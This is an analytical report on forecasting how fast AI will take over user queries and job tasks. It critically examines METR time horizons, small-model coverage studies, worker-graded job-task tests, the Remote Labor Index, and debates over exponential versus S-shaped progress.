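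Jones's grandmaster is also a single opponent, while a stream of queries is more like a whole chess club. To win 90% of its games against the club's members, a program has to beat champions as well as beginners. If the members' ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points, raising the win rate from 10% to 90% takes an improvement of about 1,100 points, or 22 years. The same steady progress raises the win rate more gradually when the opponents vary more.

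### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All these conversions, except the one for chess, assume that difficulty for AI rises regularly with the time a query takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, without assuming a regular pattern. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

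In the lognormal stream, 46% of queries take between 2 and 30 minutes. If these are all about equally hard for AI, the share it handles would jump when it became good enough for them and then rise slowly. A forecaster who extrapolated from the jump would overestimate later growth.

The same model can also have very different horizons under different conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how the model does when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its horizon is then probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tests differ from METR's, so the comparison with a working week isn't exact, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A company that turns off reasoning to get quicker or cheaper replies may get a much less capable system.

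Some tasks are hard for AI for reasons mostly unrelated to their length. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An experienced person may need only a few minutes to see that an argument is bad.

The order of difficulty can change too. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out programming, mathematics and question answering. Erdil argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already partly do but badly underestimates progress on other tasks, for which forecasters should instead consider the data and computing power each task requires. On this view, a new training method could move a whole class of queries from impossible to routine, and AI's share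 of queries would rise faster than any smooth curve predicts.

### Software tasks and user queries

METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. METR warns that most jobs are messier and that the AI systems it tested did worse on messier tasks.

METR bases its human task times on people who are new to the material, more like freelancers than employees in their own jobs. A contractor might need an hour to work out something that an experienced support employee answers in five minutes. An AI with a one-hour time horizon by METR's measure may therefore only handle tasks that take that employee up to five minutes.

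*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's method with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap applied to the lognormal stream, an AI with a measured limit of eight and a half hours could do only queries of up to 15 minutes, and its share of queries would be 49% instead of 95%.

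A constant gap of that size would delay real progress by about five doublings, or 21 months at the rate since 2023. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would also make real progress slower. The comparison covers research inside AI companies, which is probably less routine than most user queries, so the gap for customer support could be smaller.

METR's follow-up work gives some support for applying its growth rate more widely, since it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. However, Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. A support chat rarely gives such a clear signal, since the customer may leave without saying whether the answer helped.

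For some queries, the time a human takes doesn't measure the difficulty for an AI. An employee might reissue a bank card in one minute, but an AI without the tool to do so will fail, however long its time horizon.

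## Tests on fixed sets of queries and tasks

Human working time is only an indirect guide to the share of queries AI can handle. A more direct test is to give successive models the same queries and count the acceptable answers. The set doesn't change, so coverage can't rise just because users start asking easier questions. Routing and adoption don't affect the result either, since the testers choose which model answers each query. A grader also checks each answer, so nobody has to guess whether a customer who didn't reply was satisfied.

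The comparison is fair only if the grading and the method of choosing models also stay the same. If testers grade one model's answers in the first year and keep the best of twenty answers in the second, coverage will rise even if no model has improved. Another weakness of public test sets is that developers may have trained newer models on the questions, knowingly or not.

### A million queries for small models

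In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) asked how many queries that now go to large models in data centres could go to a small model on a person's own computer. They therefore measured how much one AI model could take over from another, not how much AI could take over from staff. The researchers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, counted a model as small if it uses at most 20 billion parameters at a time. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

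The tests used four sets of queries, and each query was a single message with no follow-up. The last two columns give the coverage of the best small model (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B) and the share of queries that at least one of the small models got right.

| Test set | Queries | What counts as success | Best single model | Any small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real ChatGPT prompts | 500,000 | Win or tie against a larger model | 88.9% | 97.8% |
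| NaturalReasoning: mostly science and mathematics | 500,000 | Agrees with a reference answer | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice knowledge questions | 12,000 | Correct option | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| SuperGPQA: graduate-level questions | 26,500 | Correct option | 51.5% | 77.0% |

For the chats, the larger model was Qwen3-235B, and another language model judged the replies. The judge first wrote its own answer to the prompt, then compared the small model's reply with Qwen3-235B's. It considered only correctness if the question was technical, and also qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness if the question was open-ended. The small model succeeded if the judge rated its reply better or equal.

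This is a weaker standard than solving the user's problem, because two equally wrong answers also tie. The judge's preferences may also affect the results. GPT-5 scored only 81.9% on the same chats, seven points below GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model. It seems very unlikely that GPT-5 was the less capable of the two, so the score probably partly reflects style. The paper names the judge as GPT-4o in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If it was Qwen3-235B, the model was grading replies against its own.

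To measure progress, the researchers took the best small model of each year and paired it with a leading machine of the time:

| Year | Model | Machine's memory | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | 24 GB | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 128 GB | 71.3% |

In two years, the share of queries that still needed a large model fell from 77% to 29%. Some of that drop came from machines with more memory. GPT-OSS-120B would not fit in the memory of the 2023 machine because it has 120 billion parameters, even though it uses only a fraction of them for each word. These figures fairly reflect what people could run at home or in an office, but they overstate how fast models of a fixed size improved.

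The 71% is also a plain average of four scores, not a share of the million queries. The paper elsewhere gives GPT-OSS-120B's coverage as 71.4%, which is exactly the average of its four scores. That average gives 12,000 multiple-choice questions the same weight as 500,000 chats. If every query counts equally, the model's coverage is 76%, and on the chats alone it is 89%. All these figures come from the same answers, so a forecaster's choice among them should depend on which mix of queries looks most like the stream being forecast.

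Progress was slower on hard questions. The researchers sorted a sample of reasoning questions by the size of the smallest 2025 model that could answer them. On the hardest questions that at least one model could answer, the success rate of small models rose from 8% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. On the questions that every model had failed, it rose from 3% to 5%. The low 2025 rate for this group was almost guaranteed, since the group included only questions that the 2025 models had failed.

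### Credit for the best of twenty answers

The study is better known for the claim that local models can answer 88.7% of queries. This higher figure counts a query as answered if any of more than 20 small models got it right. In their retrospective, *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) say more carefully that "some local LM" (language model) can answer these queries.

Choosing the best of many answers raises a score even when the answerers know nothing. Each MMLU-Pro question has ten options. If 20 models guessed at random, the chance that at least one picked the right option would be

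1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Real models know a lot, and they tend to make the same mistakes, so the true inflation is much smaller than this. But inflation affects any score that keeps the best of many attempts. On three of the four test sets, the small models together beat the best of three leading large models, including GPT-5. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to the selection, since the small models had 20 chances and the large models had three.

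The 88.7% figure is the upper limit for a perfect router, where a router is the software that decides which model gets each query. No router could deliver that share to users without knowing which of the 20 answers is correct. The limit itself is uncertain, because one table in the paper puts the any-model share for NaturalReasoning at 63.0%, below the best single model's 64.9%. The any-model share can't be the lower of the two if both figures cover the same models and questions.

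The researchers also simulated how perfect and imperfect routers would divide a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries among four small models and one large one. A perfect router sent 80.7% of the queries to small models and cut energy use by 80%. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64%.

In this simulation, a badly routed query always ends up with the large model, so the router's mistakes waste energy but never produce a bad answer. A real router also sends some queries to a small model that will get them wrong. In Elbakoury and colleagues' example, where nothing identifies the hard queries in advance, a cheap model with 90% coverage could safely take only 11% of queries. The 71% is a safer starting point for a forecast, because one model achieved it without help from anyone who knew the answers.

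There are no newer coverage figures, and the May 2026 retrospective repeats the old ones. Saad-Falcon and Narayan add that local models can now handle nearly all chat and simple retrieval, while large models are still better at coding and tasks in a web browser.

### Workers grade AI on 6,648 job tasks

A test of whether AI can replace people needs tasks from people's jobs and graders who know the work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech research group built such a test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 tasks in American occupations. GPT-4 selected the 63% on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the working time. GPT-5 then turned each of these tasks into specific scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer.

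The team tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each scenario went to five models, so successive models did not always answer the same scenarios. The graders were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Nobody told them that the answers came from AI.

Graders scored each answer from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. A 7 meant the answer was good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant average quality, and a 9 meant superior quality. By July 2026 the team had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. They had discarded and replaced about 43% of the responses they first collected because graders failed attention checks or showed other signs of carelessness.

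About 60% of the answers scored 7 or more. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 50%, and installation and repair had the highest, at 69%, though the sample leaves out purely physical work. Office and administrative support, probably the closest category to answering user queries, had a rate of 64%. These rates are averages across all 41 models, including small and outdated ones, so the best models did better.

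The 60% applies only to the work left after filtering, not to all work. The selection had already removed more than a third of job tasks, and GPT-5 had rejected scenarios that required anything other than text. An AI system also wrote the scenarios, which may have made them tidier than the requests people get from colleagues.

### How success falls with task length

METR's curve relates an AI's success to the time a task takes a person, and Mertens and colleagues fitted one of the same kind. Their graders estimated how long each task would take, which is less reliable than METR's method of timing people at work. The equation is

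log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(T)

where T is the human time in minutes, α sets the overall level of success, and β is the change in the log-odds each time the task gets ten times as long. With all the models together, α is 1.02 and β is −0.27. When the researchers fitted METR's data, they got a β of −1.08, four times as steep.

The next table shows the difference, with both curves set to the same success rate on a 100-minute task so that only their slopes differ.

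| Human time | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 55% | 35% |
| 10,000 minutes (about four working weeks) | 49% | 16% |

By the workers' ratings, a task that takes a month is only moderately harder for AI than one that takes ten minutes. The two slopes are about 0.12 and 0.47 when expressed as β, the effect of the horizon on the odds in the earlier formula for METR's curve. METR's curves for recent models are steeper than both, at 0.6 to 0.95.

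Because the slope is so flat, the time horizon is a poor summary of ability. For the best models of August 2025, the fitted trend implies an 80% horizon of less than five minutes and a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 hours, far longer than almost any task in the data. The doubling time is also misleading. The task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's tests, but success rates rose by only about 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues warn that when the curve is nearly flat, a tiny improvement greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 50%, and they prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

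### Why the two slopes differ

One explanation Mertens and colleagues consider for the gap is that METR's tasks include some that take a person only seconds. AI almost always gets these right, which could make the curve look steeper. But removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99.

Errors in the graders' time estimates could flatten a curve by mixing up long and short tasks. The researchers added random errors to the task times in a simulation and found that the typical estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27. They consider errors that large implausible, though smaller ones may explain part of the gap. Averaging over many different models can also flatten a curve, but few of the models' individual curves were steeper.

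They find it most promising to explain the gap by differences in the work. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, while many office tasks have more than one acceptable result. They suggest this might matter because one mistake does less damage when a long task is mostly a larger amount of loosely connected work. Success then falls more slowly with length than it does when one bad step ruins the whole task, as in Ord's model.

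The subject of the work can't be the whole explanation, though it fits METR's results well. In the study, computer and mathematical occupations, whose work is the most like METR's tasks, have a slope of −0.29, about the same as the overall slope.

The format of the test probably matters too. Each model answered in at most 700 words, from a scenario that contained everything it needed. Much of what makes a month-long project hard is finding information, working with other people and fixing problems, and a short written answer requires none of these. The researchers point out that the word limit could instead have made long tasks look harder, but 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

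### Sudden or gradual takeover

The study's title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing at a group of tasks to succeeding at them, then moves on to slightly longer ones. In a rising tide, it improves slowly on all tasks at once. A steep slope points to a wave, because most of each improvement goes to tasks near the model's limit, while a flat slope points to a tide. Models released in 2025 did better than earlier ones by about the same amount on the log-odds scale at every task length, which is consistent with a tide.

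How sudden the change feels also depends on how fast the curve moves. To measure this, the researchers added a term for the release date and fitted the equation to the best models of each quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(T) + 0.411 × R

R is the number of years from the start of 2023 to the model's release. The slope differs slightly from −0.27 because this version uses only the leading models.

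An increase of 0.411 a year in the log-odds means the odds of success grow by 51% a year, or 3.5% a month. Under this trend, AI takes almost 11 years to go from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length. METR's data give a slope of −1.08 and a horizon that doubles every 129 days, so the same change takes nearly five years. With the steeper curves of recent models, it takes between 2.4 and 3.7 years.

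The rising tide may not describe what workers will experience. The data show that success depends little on how long a task takes, but they don't show that each task improves gradually. Suppose AI goes overnight from useless to reliable at writing safety notices, then a few months later does the same at checking invoices, and that tasks like these come in all lengths. The average success rate would rise smoothly at every length, but the people who check invoices would be taken by surprise. The study offers some evidence against an extreme version of this, since most groups of occupations improved by similar amounts. But those groups are broad, and individual tasks have too few ratings to track their progress.

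The trend also gives a rate to compare with Calacanis's 10% a month. If the odds grow by 51% a year, going from two-thirds of queries to 98% takes 7.8 years, compared with 34 months if they grow by 10% a month. The mix of short and long queries hardly affects the 7.8-year figure, because the slope is so flat.

### The projection to 2030

If the trend continues, the equation predicts that by 2030 AI's results on most of these tasks will be "good enough to use" 88% to 97% of the time. For superior quality, the range is 78% to 91%. An earlier version of the study, from spring 2026, used fewer ratings and found slightly slower progress.

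| | Spring 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Job tasks | More than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | More than 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Slope | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Failure rate halves every | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Task length at a given success rate doubles every | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success | 80% to 95% by 2029 | 88% to 97% by 2030 |

The two projections nearly agree, because moving the July one back by a year gives about 83% to 96%. The results stayed similar as the number of ratings more than tripled. The doubling time changed the most, which is another reason not to rely on it here.

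Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. They think growth in computing power and improvements in hardware and algorithms may all slow down. They also got similar results with a differently shaped curve, so the projection doesn't depend on the exact formula.

"Upper bound" is too strong as a claim about AI's ability, because the projection extends a constant rate and progress can speed up as well as slow down. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so it can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since. METR's later tests had shown no slowdown by November 2026.

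For a 100-minute task, the equation gives a success rate of 71% for a model released in August 2025, 81% for one released at the end of 2026, and 94% for one released at the start of 2030. If the odds of success grew twice as fast from August 2025, the 2030 figure would be 99%. Running the same tasks on current models could show fairly cheaply which rate is closer to the truth.

The results are more reasonably read as an upper bound on how much work AI will actually take over. The researchers stress that they measured capability, not adoption. A company may find that the information given in a test scenario is scattered across five of its own systems, or that connecting an AI to them costs more than it saves.

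### From answers to finished work

Both studies leave out much of what happens when an AI system serves real users. The queries contain all the necessary context, and the model answers once, in text. It doesn't open files, ask questions or change anything in another system. Graders may also approve a plausible answer with a mistake that would only have become apparent later.

A revision of *Intelligence per Watt* adds two small tests of tasks that take several steps, and small models do much worse on these than on single messages. GPT-OSS-120B, which had 71% coverage on single messages, completed 28% of 80 tasks that required operating a computer through typed commands. On 165 questions that called for tools such as web search, the best score on a local machine was 14%, from a newer model, MiniMax-M2.5. The same model scored only 16% in a data centre, so the low score was due mainly to the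 kind of task, not the machine.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product, which human evaluators compare with the professional's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

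*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the index of that name, reported that the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Eight months later, in mid-2026, the highest rate was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

The MIT equation predicts that a model released in mid-2026 would succeed about 73% of the time on an 11.5-hour written task. On the index's freelance projects of about that length, the best agent succeeded 16% of the time. The index's stricter standard probably explains only a small part of the gap. In the spring version of the MIT study, requiring average quality instead of a usable answer lowered success on a 100-minute task by about 11 percentage points. Most of the rest presumably comes from the work itself, since a client who needs a working 3D model or an edited video can't use a description of one.

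The low score rose quickly, however. It went from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, which multiplied the odds of success by about seven. The MIT trend would take nearly five years to do the same. The early figure is imprecise because it represents only six of 240 projects, and the top score may come from a different agent each time. But even if the true starting rate was 5%, the odds more than tripled. A forecaster who had seen only the 2.5% would have had good reason to call this work safe for years, but if the growth since then continued, AI would do most of it within another year.

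Neither forecast would be about whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but note that the projects are still well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and written it down, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

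## Saturation and the last queries

The share of queries that AI handles can stop rising well below 100%. At companies that use Comm100's chatbots, for example, bots closed about 34% of all chats in both 2024 and 2025. A share's ceiling is the level at which it would settle if conditions such as the tools, the customers and the rules for passing chats to staff stayed the same.

The S-shaped curve in the earlier calculations levels off at 100%. To give it a lower ceiling K, a forecaster writes

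s(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

where *a* sets the starting point and *b* the speed. The share now rises fastest at half the ceiling. The quantity that grows at a constant rate is s ÷ (K − s), the number of queries AI handles for each one it could still take over. If that ratio grows by 10% a month, a service goes from two-thirds to 98% in 34 months with a ceiling of 100%, and in about 41 months with a ceiling of 99%. With a ceiling of 98% or less, it never gets there.

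### Fitting a ceiling to three years of data

The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. While the share is far below K, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1, so the curve is nearly

s(t) ≈ K × e^a × e^(b × t)

Only the product of K and e^a affects the early curve, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged. For example, two services could both start at 1% and grow at the rate above, one with a ceiling of 60% and the other with a ceiling of 100%. They would reach 8.6% and 9.0% after two years, and 50% and 75% after five.

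Data from beyond the midpoint help more, but only to a limited extent. In coverage tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the best small AI model of each year answered 23.2% of test queries acceptably in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Dividing 1 by each of these shares gives 4.31, 2.05 and 1.40. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, these reciprocals approach 1 ÷ K, and each yearly drop is the same fraction of the one before. The drops are 2.26 and 0.65, so the fraction is 29%. All later drops add up to 0.26, so the reciprocals settle at 1.14 and the ceiling is 1 ÷ 1.14, or 88%.

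That curve passes exactly through all three points, but this is no evidence for it, because the formula has three adjustable numbers. The measurements also have errors of about two percentage points (one standard deviation across repeated runs). Curves with quite different ceilings fit within those errors:

| Ceiling | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 21.3% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 74% | 75% |
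| 88% | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% | 82% | 86% |
| 100% | 23.7% | 47.2% | 71.9% | 88% | 95% |
| Measured | 23.2% ± 1.9 | 48.7% ± 2.7 | 71.3% ± 2.2 | | |

The curve with the 75% ceiling is the least likely of the three because it misses every measurement by a full standard deviation. The other two are hard to tell apart, but they imply very different workloads for large models in 2027. Large models would still have to answer 14% of queries if the ceiling is 88%, but only 5% if it is 100%.

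The uncertainty is even larger because the 71.3% averages four tests with very different scores. Each test may have its own ceiling, which a single curve fitted to the average would hide. A forecaster can learn more about a ceiling by reading the failures than by fitting the curve.

### What keeps queries with people

Even if a support department's AI never made a mistake, people would still handle some of the department's 1,000 monthly queries, for reasons like those in the next table. The numbers are invented, and each query is counted only once.

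| Why a person still handles the query | Queries | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI lacks the necessary information | 60 | Sometimes |
| The AI may not issue refunds or change accounts | 80 | Only indirectly |
| Someone has to do something physical | 20 | No |
| The customer insists on a person | 50 | Sometimes |
| A law or company policy requires a person | 30 | Only if the rule changes |

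These add up to 240 queries, so the ceiling is 76%. The ceiling rises to 84% if the company lets the AI issue refunds and change accounts, and to 90% if it also connects the AI to the missing records. Both changes work with the model the company already has.

A better model can make up for some missing information. It might notice that an order number is missing and ask for it, or find the right paragraph in a badly organised manual. But it can't locate a lost parcel without access to the courier's records. Companies decide whether a model can issue refunds, and they often withhold permission because they fear mistakes, so a model that makes fewer mistakes may get permission sooner.

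Physical work, such as replacing a broken router, needs a technician however good the model is. Whether the AI has handled such a query depends on the definition. If the AI books the visit and the customer leaves the conversation satisfied, the query would count as resolved under Intercom's rules.

Customers who want to reach a person are harder to count. Neely (2026), in *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)*, cites a Gartner survey in which 87% of customers said that companies using AI must give them a way to reach a person, and an Alchemer survey in which 44% said AI had already made this harder. Both figures come through an advocacy group that campaigns on the issue, and Neely advises treating them as campaign material. The 87% figure also doesn't cap AI's share of queries at 13%, because customers can want that option without using it. AI's share is limited by how many customers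 actually ask for a person, which depends on how prominently the company offers one.

Some companies keep people because they misjudged how much work they would still need people to do. According to Neely, Commonwealth Bank in Australia cut 45 customer service roles in 2025 in favour of an AI voice system, then reversed the decision within weeks and admitted the roles weren't redundant.

Laws mostly protect people from automated decisions rather than automated answers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, for example when a contract makes the decision necessary, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene. The rule may cover a refused loan, but not a question about opening hours. Public bodies can also choose to keep people involved.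 Since January 2026, a pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has used AI to help human reviewers assess requests for treatment in six states. These requests belong in the unresolved share even if the AI does most of the reading.

Errors in a test's answer key can also cap scores. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google report encountering this problem while writing easy questions for AI models. They had 251 groups of related questions that most people could solve, but discarded 115 after an audit found ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. If scores flatten at 90% on a less carefully checked test, forecasters should suspect errors in the test before concluding that AI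 has reached its limit.

### Harder queries for staff

As AI takes over the easy queries, the ones that reach staff get harder on average. In the earlier example, half the queries were easy, 30% moderate and 20% hard, and the AI succeeded on 95%, 60% and 10% of them, respectively. Out of 1,000 queries, that leaves staff with 25 easy ones, 120 moderate ones and 180 hard ones, so the share of hard queries rises from 20% of all queries to more than half of those staff handle.

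If easy queries take an employee five minutes, moderate ones ten and hard ones thirty, the average query takes 11.5 minutes. Once the AI handles 67.5% of the queries, the average for those left to employees rises to 20.7 minutes. The AI therefore saves only 42% of the working time, and a manager who cut two-thirds of the staff would soon have a long queue.

Progress also slows later because the remaining queries are harder. If the AI's odds of success double repeatedly on every query, regardless of difficulty, the first doubling adds 7 percentage points to its share, mostly from queries of moderate difficulty, and the sixth adds 2. Reaching a 98% share takes about 6.6 doublings, compared with 4.6 if all the queries had been equally hard from the start. If the odds grow by 10% a month, the AI gets there in 48 months instead of 33.

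The last queries can take the most work to automate even when none of them is especially difficult. Say a company's queries fall into 200 topics, and the second most common topic has half as many queries as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. Engineers write one procedure per topic, starting with the most common. The first 28 procedures cover two-thirds of the queries. To cover 98%, the engineers have to write another 150. The last of these covers about one query in a thousand, and the company may reasonably decide that it is cheaper to have an employee answer those queries.

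The queries left to staff are less skewed toward hard ones when some stay with staff for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A customer who insists on a person may only want to know the opening hours, and a company that hasn't connected its AI to email still sends staff every easy email. Handling time is an imperfect measure of how hard the remaining queries are, because employees may also take longer with a customer who arrives angry after ten minutes with a bot.

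### Getting easy questions right every time

Some of the queries AI gets wrong are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question without tools. The median time was about a minute.

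Eighteen models answered every question six times. The two scores calculated from the results are the chance that a single answer is correct and the chance that 16 answers to one family of questions (four to each version) are all correct.

| Model | One answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
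| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models average 97% of answers correct and get all 16 answers right in 86% of families. If their mistakes were scattered at random, the second figure would be only 61%. It is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It answers correctly 97.8% of the time and gives four correct answers in a row to the same question 97.5% of the time, so it nearly always fails the few questions it ever gets wrong.

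The relevant figure is 97% for a service that answers each query once. A company deciding which types of query to leave unsupervised wants every version of a question answered correctly for every customer who asks. By this standard, the best models could handle about 86% of these question types unsupervised.

An error rate of 3% can leave people working on far more than 3% of queries. If AI answered 10,000 queries a day at that rate, the company would send out about 300 wrong answers without knowing which ones were wrong. It can accept these errors if they are harmless. If each could cost a customer money, the company may have an employee read every reply before it goes out, so the share that AI handles alone falls to zero.

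The company could catch some errors by asking the model twice and comparing the answers. This exposes mistakes that the model makes on some runs but not others, which account for about half of the shortfall across the 18 models. The other half comes from questions that a model gets wrong every time, so the two answers may well agree. Changing supplier might not help either, because different models can fail the same question. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused little trouble.

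Testing a few examples of each query type is also a weak safeguard. When one of the better models fails in a family of four versions, it usually fails on only one and gets the other three right on every run. Sixteen correct answers in a row to one question are still consistent with an error rate as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 correct answers in a row.

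These results probably make AI look less reliable than it is on ordinary queries. The test included only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects, which matter little in a text chat about a late payment. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time.

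In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This type of mistake is more worrying for customer support because support queries often look like a common problem with one unusual detail.

People aren't perfectly reliable on these questions either. Individual testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower share than the best models got across the whole set. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer all four versions repeatedly, so nobody knows how people would score on the stricter measure. For a company, the fair comparison is between the AI's errors and its own staff's, including how easily each can be noticed and corrected.

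### When new abilities raise the ceiling

Extrapolating from these difficulties may be too pessimistic, because a new ability can remove a whole class of failures at once. In the hypothetical department, 80 queries need a refund or a change to an account. As soon as the AI has a working refund tool and permission to use it, many of them will no longer need a person. A curve fitted to the AI's share of queries over the previous year would not predict when that happens.

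*Humanity's First Exam* allows a partial test of this argument, because Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its chance of getting a whole family right from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions.

Many of the visual failures went away within one model generation. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right on 31% of visual families, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, did so on 62%. It would have been wrong to conclude that vision was a hard limit just because reasoning hadn't helped.

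New abilities also give an AI new ways to fail. An AI that only explains the refund policy can mislead a customer, but once it issues refunds, it can also pay the wrong person. Companies may respond by capping the refunds it can issue, leaving larger ones to staff.

Ceilings therefore tend to rise in steps, and the steps can end for lack of funding before they reach a technical limit. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as an example. Each generation of engines, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next generation. For the same reason, the company with 200 topics may never write its 179th procedure.

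### The dispute over exponential and S-shaped trends

A 2026 debate about METR's time horizons was also mainly about whether AI will keep gaining new abilities. Ge and colleagues argued in February that growth in these horizons could be S-shaped and might soon level off. The version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, changed the title from a question to a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract is more cautious, with the stated aim of showing how fragile exponential forecasts are.

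Their simplest curve, which predicted a plateau below about five hours, failed almost immediately. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above the predicted plateau. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

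One such estimate is weak evidence. METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the human task times could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, and couldn't rule out a reduction of 60%. But later models had much longer horizons, up to the 40-hour working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, and even a 60% reduction wouldn't bring that down to five hours.

An Astral Codex Ten essay describes the failed curve as one of a series of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected solar power to stop growing, but both trends continued. According to the essay, every exponential ends eventually, but it is a mistake to assume that the end comes at the time of the analysis.

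For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, the essay recommends a rule called Lindy's law, under which a trend that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. The chance that it continues for at least *t* more years is

T ÷ (T + t)

If the trend in AI progress began in 2019, it was seven years old by May 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years was 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Ge and colleagues would say that a second trend began when reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That trend was about 1.7 years old by May 2026, so the same rule gives it a 54% chance of ending within two years. The rule therefore can't settle the dispute, which is partly about whether there has been one trend or two.

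Ge and colleagues' two-technology model is harder to refute than their simple curve. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that, so AI models from early 2026 couldn't test it. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues shows continued exponential growth, which counts against a plateau in mid-2026.

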